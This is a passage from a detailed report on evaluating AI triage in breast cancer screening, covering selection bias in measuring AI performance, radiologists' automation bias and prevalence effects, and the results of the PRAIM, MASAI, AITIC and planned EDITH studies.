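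The records can also omit the cancers the AI missed. If the service counts only cancers found at screening, every one of them comes from a case the AI referred, so the AI appears to have a sensitivity of 100% however many cancers were in the cases it closed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general problem that outcomes are available only for a non-random part of the population when an earlier decision determines who gets tested.

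Rising accuracy does not prove that retraining is safe. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained an image classifier 90 times on a growing collection of images, some of which the classifier had labelled. The classifier's bias towards the label "dog" grew, and it grew faster when the classifier had labelled a larger share of the images. Overall accuracy still improved, because the collection grew from 50,000 images to 500,000.

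*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes adding some randomness to which cases the software flags, then weighting the results to represent everyone. In simulations, this corrected the difference between observed and actual performance. A screening service could do something similar by having radiologists read a random sample of low-scoring cases. But if radiologists can find only 5 of the 21 cancers in the closed cases, even reading all 60,000 cases would leave 16 cancers labelled wrongly.

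The other remedy is to wait for later screening rounds, which the developers of the PRAIM software used to confirm that mammograms labelled normal were normal. This works as long as radiologists read the later mammogram. Once the AI closes cases on its own, it may also close the same woman's next mammogram, and it would then be confirming its own label.

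## Checking how experts perform on the cases left to them

Screening services usually know how many cancers each radiologist finds and how many healthy women each one recalls. Those figures come from ordinary worklists and may not hold for the 40,000 mammograms that the AI refers in the invented population. Removing the easiest normal mammograms raises a radiologist's false positive rate even if every decision stays the same. The decisions may also change, because cancer is more common among the referred cases (1.7% instead of 0.7%) and each case may come with an AI score. Experiments suggest that either change can lead an expert to read the same image differently.

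### Whether experts find more when disease is less rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when the target appeared half the time, 16% when it appeared 10% of the time and 30% when it appeared 1% of the time. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and are less willing to call an ambiguous shape a target.

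Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal worklist of a Boston hospital, where the prevalence of cancer was about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

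A higher detection rate can mean that readers see cancers better, or only that they call more mammograms suspicious. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of cancers flagged) − z(share of healthy cases flagged)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If readers only become more willing to flag cases, both shares rise and d′ stays about the same.

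*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a similar comparison from Sweden. Three radiologists shared the double reading of 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and the researchers compared the results with the original screening decisions. The d′ values below follow from the published rates.

| Setting | Cancers flagged | Healthy cases flagged | d′ |
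|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, clinic, about 1% cancer | 70% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory, 50% cancer | 88% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, list with 50% cancer | 81% | 33% | 1.3 |

Readers flagged more cases in both enriched lists, although the rise in false alarms in Boston could be chance. But d′ rose in one study and fell sharply in the other. Prevalence was not the only thing that changed in either comparison. The Boston radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment, and the Swedish readers lacked the earlier mammograms and reported symptoms that the original radiologists could see. Evans and colleagues also cite laboratory work by Gur and others in which prevalence changed readers' confidence ratings but not their ability to separate diseased images from healthy ones.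 Enrichment therefore most likely leads readers to lower their own threshold for flagging a case, and a service should expect more false alarms along with any extra cancers.

The effect may be small in the invented service. If misses change steadily with the logarithm of prevalence, Wolfe's figures imply about 5 percentage points fewer misses when prevalence rises from 0.7% to 1.7%. The drop may be even smaller, since Evans and colleagues thought their test cases, which raised prevalence from about 0.3% to 1%, were unlikely to affect reading. The change would be larger in a service that closed more cases. In the Norwegian data of Hovda and colleagues, closing 90% of examinations would raise prevalence among the rest from 0.8% to 6.1%.

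Rarity is more of a worry when people still read the low-scoring cases. In the invented population, only 1 in 3,000 of these cases shows a cancer, far below the lowest prevalence in Wolfe's experiment. If a service has a radiologist read them separately as a precaution, the rarity of cancer would discourage the careful search it wants. It would probably do better to mix these mammograms with the others.

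### How experts respond to a wrong AI result

The experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, is the best-known evidence of automation bias in radiology. Its moderately experienced readers gave correct ratings 81.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. But the experiment had no readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out. The gap therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the size of each is unknown.

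*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) did include unaided readings. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, the researchers gave them invented AI results, 12 of which were wrong. The table covers only those 12 cases.

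| Condition | Cancers missed (4 cases) | False alarms (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The harm is clear, but its size is uncertain. The analysis included only five radiologists, so each figure for missed cancers is based on 20 decisions.

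Wrong AI results can also affect where radiologists look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was normal. Readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that a wrong "normal" result can lead radiologists to stop searching before they find evidence against it.

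Experience may protect readers against some AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers called it unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, however, experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

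AI output can also cancel the effect of enrichment. When the Swedish radiologists reread their list with AI six weeks later, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and seeing its output moved the readers' thresholds back towards that level. They changed a reading from "suspicious" to "normal" 168 times and from "normal" to "suspicious" only six times. In 57 of the 168 readings changed to "normal", the woman had cancer.

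### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. In the experiment, first published in 2023, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, both or neither. The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's stated probability and the judgment of five chest specialists. Clinical history reduced this error by 4.0%. AI predictions moved the radiologists' answers 18.3% closer to the AI's and made reading about 4% slower, but did not significantly reduce average error.

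The average conceals gains and losses. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. To explain this, the researchers modelled how radiologists combine the two sources:

log odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds without AI

If the evidence term counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading, both weights should be 1. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI much too little weight. But that mistake cannot explain why they did worse, because a radiologist who made no other error would still move in the right direction, just not far enough.

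The second mistake was to treat the AI's output as independent evidence, although the AI had analysed the same X-ray. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain finding, and for one patient a radiologist puts the probability at 60% and the AI puts it at 30%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would go up to 64%, because 30% is twice the usual rate. But if the AI usually gives much more than 30% for X-rays that look this suspicious to a radiologist, its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate.

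The researchers estimate that this mistake leads radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those, their error rose by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 25.1% of assessments where they should move in the right direction without overshooting, their error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, where they might overshoot, it rose by 0.032. The average change across all assessments was almost zero.

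A different measure of the same data shows a small gain. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, counted right and wrong answers on 15 findings and found that accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more, as did those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But between radiologists who differed by a typical amount on either trait, the gain differed by well under one percentage point, which is too little for a service to use in deciding who should see the AI's output.

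### Whether experts and AI do better together

Results from many other tasks fit this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, expressing differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

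Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study that found both outcomes with the same experimental design. The AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were real or fake, they were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

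Their update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, with AI agents doing the searching and data extraction. Almost none of the studies were in the 2024 review, but the pattern is the same. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (−0.35). Results were better in experiments that divided the work between people and AI. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helps. The newer finding supports coarse-to-fine splits, but only weakly, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

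If the AI closes the cases it handles best, experts may be stronger than the AI on the referred cases, and the meta-analysis would then predict a gain from combining the two. But the AI is also less certain about those cases, and uncertain predictions made the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment perform worse. That experiment seems the better guide because it compared cases within one diagnostic task, while the meta-analysis compared different tasks. A service should therefore not assume that showing experts the AI's output on referred cases will help.

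### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to hide the score. In the best division of X-rays that Agarwal and colleagues calculated for one common finding, radiologists read up to 51% of cases, most of them without the AI's output. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, hiding the output on uncertain cases made almost no difference, so hiding it seems to do little harm. But radiologists who know how the list was made still know that the AI did not clear anyone on it. Hiding the output also removes marks that can help. Bernstein's radiologists found more cancers when a correct AI result came with a box than when it did not.

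Reading a case before seeing the AI's answer keeps that answer from influencing the expert's first search, but it doesn't teach the expert how to weigh the answer afterwards. Showing the AI's advice later had mixed results in the experiments by Cabitza and colleagues. In the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The researchers combined their answers with those of 33 others who had at least two weeks between readings, and found both mistakes in the combined data.

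Telling radiologists when the AI is unreliable is promising but barely tested. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a conference study of software that sorted its mammogram results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain results, for which radiologists should rely on their own judgment. Sensitivity was 95% with this software (the article's summary has 93%), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. However, about a third of the mammograms that unaided readers called normal showed cancer, so the test set must have had far more disease than a screening list. The study found no significant difference in overall ability to distinguish cancers from healthy cases. Across the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either.

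Accountability could make experts either less or more likely to defer to AI. According to the RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch suggested that users who feel accountable for their own decisions may show less automation bias. Yet Bernstein's radiologists raised more false alarms when they believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, perhaps because overruling it would leave a record. A service could make cases where experts agreed with a wrong AI result as open to review as those where they disagreed with a right one. It should also tell experts whether an opinion came from an AI or a person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected the first opinion in 19.1% of readings when they knew this, and in 13.6% when they did not.

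Inserting known cancers into the worklist might counter the effect of rarity, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes that effect as difficult to mitigate. Raising prevalence from 1.7% to 10% among 40,000 referred mammograms would also require adding about 3,700 mammograms with cancer. Far fewer are enough to measure how often radiologists miss cancers, and Evans and colleagues proposed using their method for this kind of audit. The service would need to keep the invented patients out of its official records, as Evans and colleagues did.

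### Measuring each effect before launch

A service can estimate the effect of the case mix without new readings by running the AI on past mammograms and recalculating each radiologist's sensitivity and specificity on only the cases the AI would have referred. The results are the performance to expect if nobody's behaviour changes.

The service could measure radiologists' behaviour by running a trial while they still read every case. It would randomly assign referred mammograms to a separate list or an ordinary mixed one, and within each list randomly show or hide the AI's output. Comparing the lists gives the effect of enrichment, and comparing shown with hidden output gives the effect of seeing the AI's output. Testing only the finished system could miss both effects, because they may cancel out, as they partly did in Sweden.

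With 680 cancers among the referred cases, such a trial could reliably detect a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 12%, but not the 5-point fall that Wolfe's figures suggest. It would measure false alarms much more precisely, since the referred cases include more than 39,000 healthy women.

Misleading AI results on cancers are too rare for a trial of this size to assess, so they need a separate reading test. The service can collect the AI's real errors from past cases, mix them with correct results in realistic proportions, and have radiologists read each case with and without the AI output, several weeks apart. The unaided reading is essential for distinguishing errors caused by the AI from those radiologists would make anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's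 wrong suggestion. By that rule, every false alarm that Bernstein's radiologists raised after a misleading AI result would count as bias, although they had raised false alarms in 51% of readings of the same cases without AI.

A test before launch also measures radiologists while they are new to the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of the everyday use of AI to detect blood clots in the lungs, found that radiologists actively judged the AI's results instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. Their agreement with the AI changed over time, and differences between radiologists persisted. The service should therefore repeat the reading test after some months of use and look at each radiologist's results as well as the average.

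## Comparing the split with existing practice in breast screening

Reading tests and simulations can show where a split might fail, but a screening service also needs to know how the split compares with the double reading it would replace. Three large prospective studies have made that comparison: PRAIM in Germany, MASAI in Sweden and AITIC in Spain. In 2026, a French study and a Norwegian study made the same comparison using old mammograms. The table orders the studies by how much human reading the split removes. PRAIM appears twice because its researchers also calculated the effect of a design they did not use.

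| Study | Who reads the mammograms | Human readings removed | Did women go without those readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, as carried out | Two radiologists read all of them, with optional AI support | None | No |
| French study | A second radiologist skips the low-risk ones | About 38% | No, calculated afterwards |
| MASAI | One or two radiologists, depending on the AI score | 44% | Yes |
| PRAIM, recalculated | Nobody reads those tagged normal | 57% | No, calculated afterwards |
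| AITIC | Nobody reads the low-risk ones | 64% | No, radiologists also read them all without AI |
| Norwegian study | Nobody reads the low-risk ones | About 70% | No, calculated afterwards |

Every mammogram in all five studies was read by at least one radiologist, so the studies cannot show directly what happens to women whose mammograms only an AI has read.

### What a higher detection rate can mean

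Researchers can count the cancers found at screening within months, so the detection rate is usually the first result they publish. But a higher rate is not always better for the women. Suppose a new way of reading mammograms finds 100 more cancers among 100,000 women. Perhaps 30 of them would have caused symptoms before the next screen, and another 50 would have been found at that screen. The other 20 would never have caused trouble in the women's lifetimes. Finding these 20 is overdiagnosis, which can lead to unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy, yet they raise the detection rate just as the other 80 do.

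Doctors cannot tell which 20 of the 100 cancers are harmless. The worry is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still inside the milk ducts. Only some cases become invasive. If most of the additional cancers are DCIS or slow-growing, a higher detection rate is less impressive.

Interval cancers are a better test because they usually come to light through symptoms, so overdiagnosis adds few, if any, to the count. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, they make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, tend to be aggressive and have a relatively poor prognosis. In the example, a trial should eventually find 30 fewer of them per 100,000 women. Detecting that difference takes time, and also very large groups because interval cancers are rare. Even a clear fall would be only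 indirect evidence of fewer deaths, and none of the five studies has measured deaths. A commentary on AITIC in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) raises the same question about AITIC's additional cancers.

### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

PRAIM covered 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose between ordinary software and Vara's viewer, which showed the normal tags and safety-net alerts. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists had used this viewer. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in that group, only one radiologist had used it.

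Because radiologists could choose which software to use, the AI and control groups ended up with different mixes of examinations, which the researchers had not expected. The "normal" tag was already visible in the worklist, and some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to ordinary software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer could not at first enlarge all four images at once, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same program. In the AI group, 59.4% of examinations had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group, so the control group had more cancers to find.

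The researchers changed their analysis plan to correct for this. They used overlap weighting, estimating how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its pair of radiologists and its tag, and giving the most weight to examinations that could easily have been in either group. The weighting changed the results considerably.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
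| Cancers detected, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, detection was 17.6% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls in the AI group were 16% higher before weighting and slightly lower after it. The tags cannot explain the initial excess, because the AI group had more normal examinations. Most likely, some of the pairs that often used the AI viewer also recalled many women.

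This result depends heavily on adjustment, so it should be treated with some caution. Eisemann and colleagues checked the method by applying it to a placebo, an invented intervention that should make no difference. It produced a difference of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the method doesn't seem to produce a large effect where none exists, but a bias of several percent remains possible. The weighting accounts for whether an examination had a normal tag, but not for how suspicious the untagged examinations looked. If radiologists tended to move the most suspicious examinations to ordinary software, the adjusted figures would understate the benefit of the AI.

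The type of cancer found is a bigger concern. DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, accounting for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Among invasive cancers, the AI group had 30% more grade 1 cancers, the least aggressive, and 29% fewer grade 3 cancers, the most aggressive. It is hard to see why the alerts would make radiologists find fewer grade 3 cancers. The normal tags might have made them less careful, but chance or remaining differences between the groups seem at least as likely.

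This pattern could come from overdiagnosis or from early detection of cancers that would otherwise have become invasive. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say it will take two to three years of follow-up to tell how much the additional detection reduces interval cancers. PRAIM also cannot show how much work the AI saved, because the researchers could measure reading times only in the AI group.

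### Removing the second reader

In the French programme, a second radiologist reads only the mammograms that the first has called normal or benign. Tourasse and colleagues tested whether an AI could make some of these second readings unnecessary. According to the study's registration on MedPath, they used mammograms taken at six radiology centres from 2015 to 2019, a period chosen to allow two years of follow-up.

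Murphy's *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* reports that the AI classed 76.6% of 55,589 mammograms as low risk. The 183 additional recalls led to 12 cancer diagnoses, only one of them in the low-risk group. The second readers had presumably made these recalls, since the AI analysed the images years later, though Murphy credits the recalls to the AI.

The 77% in Murphy's headline refers to second readings. Since each of these mammograms also had a first reading, the saving is about 38% of all readings. Second readers found only one cancer in the roughly 42,600 mammograms for which the AI would have removed the second reading. With the invented costs from earlier, a reading is worthwhile if it finds at least one cancer per 5,000 mammograms. One cancer is very little to base an estimate on, but even a pessimistic estimate is about 1 in 7,600, still below that threshold.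 Among the remaining 13,000 mammograms, second readers found a cancer in about 1 in 1,200.

These first readers knew that a colleague would check every mammogram they called normal. They might read differently if they knew that nobody would check most of those mammograms, but old records cannot show whether they would.

MASAI tested a similar arrangement on real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Random assignment avoided PRAIM's selection problem, because radiologists did not choose which group each woman went into. In the AI group, only mammograms with the top score of 10 had two readers.

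*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancer results after two years.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
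| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| In situ cancers among these | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI triage, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than under existing practice. The 76 additional cancers came with only 83 additional recalls, so false alarms hardly changed.

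The main question was whether fewer readings would lead to more interval cancers. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, or about 35 extra cancers per 100,000 women. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening narrowly passed, since the upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20.

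This does not prove that the AI reduced interval cancers, because the true rate could be anywhere from a third lower than with double reading to nearly a fifth higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is nevertheless subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases" and gives the reduction as 12%. It also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), a difference that Gommers and colleagues present only descriptively. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the 12% reduction non-significant.

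The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but overdiagnosis can inflate it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It was 338 out of 420 (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 out of 355 (73.8%) in the control group. If all 76 additional cancers were harmless and the AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 out of 431 (78.4%). More than two-thirds of the improvement could therefore have appeared without any benefit to the women.

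That is an extreme assumption, and the additional cancers give some reason to doubt it. The position paper argues that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. This argument is weak on its own, because an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would probably also be small and confined to the breast. The in situ cancers are better evidence, because 12 of the 23 additional ones were of the highest grade, which is more likely to become invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. Overdiagnosis seems a greater worry in PRAIM, which found additional grade 1 cancers.

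Interval cancers fell by 11 while cancers found at screening rose by 76. At face value, about 65 of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists may have found them one round early, in which case the next round should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group. If it doesn't, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation. In Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, calls for studies of future rounds. The article also notes that the trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and that the researchers did not record race or ethnicity.

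MASAI also combined two changes. One reader instead of two examined most mammograms, which might increase missed cancers, and readers saw the AI's marks on the higher-scoring mammograms, which might reduce them. The trial measured only the combined effect, so a service that assigns readers the same way but doesn't show them the marks could do worse.

The AI also failed to give its top score to many of the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the AI version used in MASAI with a newer one on old mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer would have had only one reader with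 either version. Many of those cancers were probably not visible at the time, so a second reader would not have found them either.

MASAI's results may not carry over to countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes an American study, led by Emily Ambinder of Johns Hopkins Medicine, that found no significant change in detection or recall when radiologists used AI. A service with one reader per mammogram can reduce the number of readings only if AI closes some cases without a radiologist.

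### Closing cases without giving up the human reading

The PRAIM researchers recalculated their results as if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, leaving out any recall or cancer diagnosis that had followed from one. Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate was lower, at 32.6 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

The rise in detection came from AI-supported reading of examinations outside the tagged group, which a service could do without closing any cases. Detection rose by 17.6% with all examinations read, and closing the tagged ones lowered the increase slightly because radiologists in the AI group had found 20 cancers among them. When deciding whether to close cases, a service should therefore compare the split with AI-supported reading of every case, as well as with its current double reading.

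The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the untagged examinations no differently if the worklist contained nothing else.

AITIC went further by running the design alongside ordinary screening. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* reports that 31,301 women took part between March 2022 and January 2024. Of these, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis. The AI strategy closed examinations scoring 1 to 7.

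Radiologists still read these low-risk examinations under the standard strategy, which was double reading without AI. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, lists a single group of participants and "Double reading of all cases with and without Transpara software". Transpara is the AI, and its maker, ScreenPoint Medical, also states in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that each examination went through both strategies. The 63.6% saving is therefore the difference between the 62,602 readings in the standard strategy and the 22,768 in the AI strategy, and the radiologists at Córdoba did both sets.

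This paired design is much better than a randomised trial for judging closed cases, because the standard readings show which cancers the AI strategy would have missed.

| Cancers found by | Number |
|---|---|
| Both strategies | 174 |
| Standard strategy only | 24 |
| AI strategy only | 54 |

The AI strategy found 228 cancers (7.3 per 1,000 women), compared with 198 (6.3 per 1,000) for the standard strategy. Of the 24 cancers that only the standard strategy found, 11 were in cases the AI had closed. The other 13 were in cases it had referred, and the radiologists reading with AI support did not recall those women.

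ScreenPoint Medical compares 11 cancers missed with its AI to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy. But the 54 came from the referred cases, so, as in PRAIM, they support AI-supported reading and not closing the other cases.

The 11 cancers in the closed cases were 5.6% of those that the standard strategy found. That is more than the 1.8% to 3.1% in the Norwegian simulations that closed about 70% of cases, although with so few cancers the difference may be due to chance. Local rules may also explain some of the difference. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that the Córdoba programme recalls a woman if either reader wants to, with no consensus meeting. ScreenPoint Medical reports that 91% of the cancers the AI missed had been detected by only one of the two standard readers, which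 suggests that they were subtle. In a programme with consensus meetings, radiologists might have dismissed some of them anyway.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations. The savings in reading for each type of image imply that the AI closed about 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations and 10,800 ordinary mammograms. The standard readers found a cancer in about 1 in 1,000 of the closed tomosynthesis examinations and 1 in 5,400 of the closed mammograms. The numbers of cancers are small, but a service that uses both techniques should not assume that one threshold suits both.

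The 14.8% rise in recalls, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, exceeded the trial's margin of 5%, so the AI strategy failed the non-inferiority test on recalls. However, the news report *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) states that it passed. There were about 220 more recalls for 30 more cancers detected, a much less favourable ratio than in MASAI. Without a consensus meeting, nobody could overrule a radiologist who recalled a woman because of a misleading mark.

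Almost all the additional recalls and detected cancers came from ordinary mammograms. For tomosynthesis, recall and cancer detection rates stayed about the same while readings fell by 65.5%. A service that already uses tomosynthesis might therefore save reading time without more false alarms, but it would probably not find more cancers.

AITIC provides less evidence on overdiagnosis. The AI strategy found 35% more in situ cancers and 10.1% more invasive cancers, and a larger share of the invasive cancers it found were grade 1. Interval cancers cannot show whether the extra detection was useful, because each woman was screened under both strategies. If either strategy led to a recall, doctors diagnosed her cancer at screening, so it could not become an interval cancer under the other.

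A randomised trial could compare interval cancers, but it would have to be very large to assess closed cases. The 11 cancers in AITIC's closed cases amount to 35 per 100,000 women, about the same as the increase in interval cancers that MASAI's margin allowed. The invented service would lose only 5 detected cancers per 100,000 women by closing cases, and a trial the size of MASAI would almost certainly be too small to show this loss. It makes sense to use a paired study to count the cancers that closing cases would lose, and a randomised trial to find out whether the whole system leaves women better or worse off.

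The Norwegian tomosynthesis study by Moshina and colleagues had the largest reduction in reading, but it was hypothetical. Yao and Chae report an area under the curve of 0.93, meaning that the AI gave the woman with cancer the higher score in 93% of random pairs of one woman with cancer and one without. Cutting reading by about 70% would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

The AI does the first read, so Yao and Chae's term for the radiologist's part, "second read", could wrongly suggest that a person has already read the examination. Dropping only the second of two human readings would save at most half the work, so a saving of 70% means that no radiologist reads most of these examinations. The 2.7% includes only losses. Nobody recalled women because of the AI's scores, so the study cannot show whether AI support on the remaining examinations would have found enough additional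 cancers to make up for those losses.

### The British trial

The British government has announced a much larger trial, EDITH, which would involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites (Department of Health and Social Care, *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, 2025). The trial's later entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives the number as 660,000 and shows that recruitment had not started in November 2025. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) described the trial as under way.

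According to its ISRCTN entry, EDITH will randomise clinic days instead of individual women, so everyone screened at a clinic on a given day gets the same kind of reading. This should avoid the problem in PRAIM, because radiologists cannot decide case by case which group a woman belongs to. The researchers will also compare the cost of using two readers with the costs of replacing the second reader with AI and of using AI for triage.

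In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study that Eisemann and colleagues cite, one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. In the British simulation *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replacing the second reader with AI raised detection by 17.7%. When the researchers then ran the same AI at 12 working sites, without letting it affect any decisions, the data had shifted and they had to recalibrate the threshold. EDITH may face the same difficulty across its 30 sites.

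British researchers have also tried adding an AI as an extra reader while keeping all the human readers. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI helped to find 11 cancers among 10,889 women in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. That is about one more per 1,000 women, as in PRAIM and AITIC, but this arrangement does not reduce the human readers' work.

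EDITH's primary outcomes are detection and recall, so its first results will not settle the question of overdiagnosis. The University of Warwick, which is running the trial, says researchers will follow the women for a further four years through the screening programme and cancer registries. This should make EDITH far more informative about interval cancers than MASAI. If its three groups are equal in size and about 3 in 1,000 women develop an interval cancer, the rate estimated in official English guidance, each group will have around 660 interval cancers. The researchers could then estimate the ratio of interval cancer rates between two groups to within about 11%, compared with roughly a third in MASAI.

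Still, a human expert will read every image in EDITH, so the trial will not test whether an AI can safely close cases. Any triage in the trial can only change how many people read each mammogram, as in MASAI.

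## What trials outside breast screening have found

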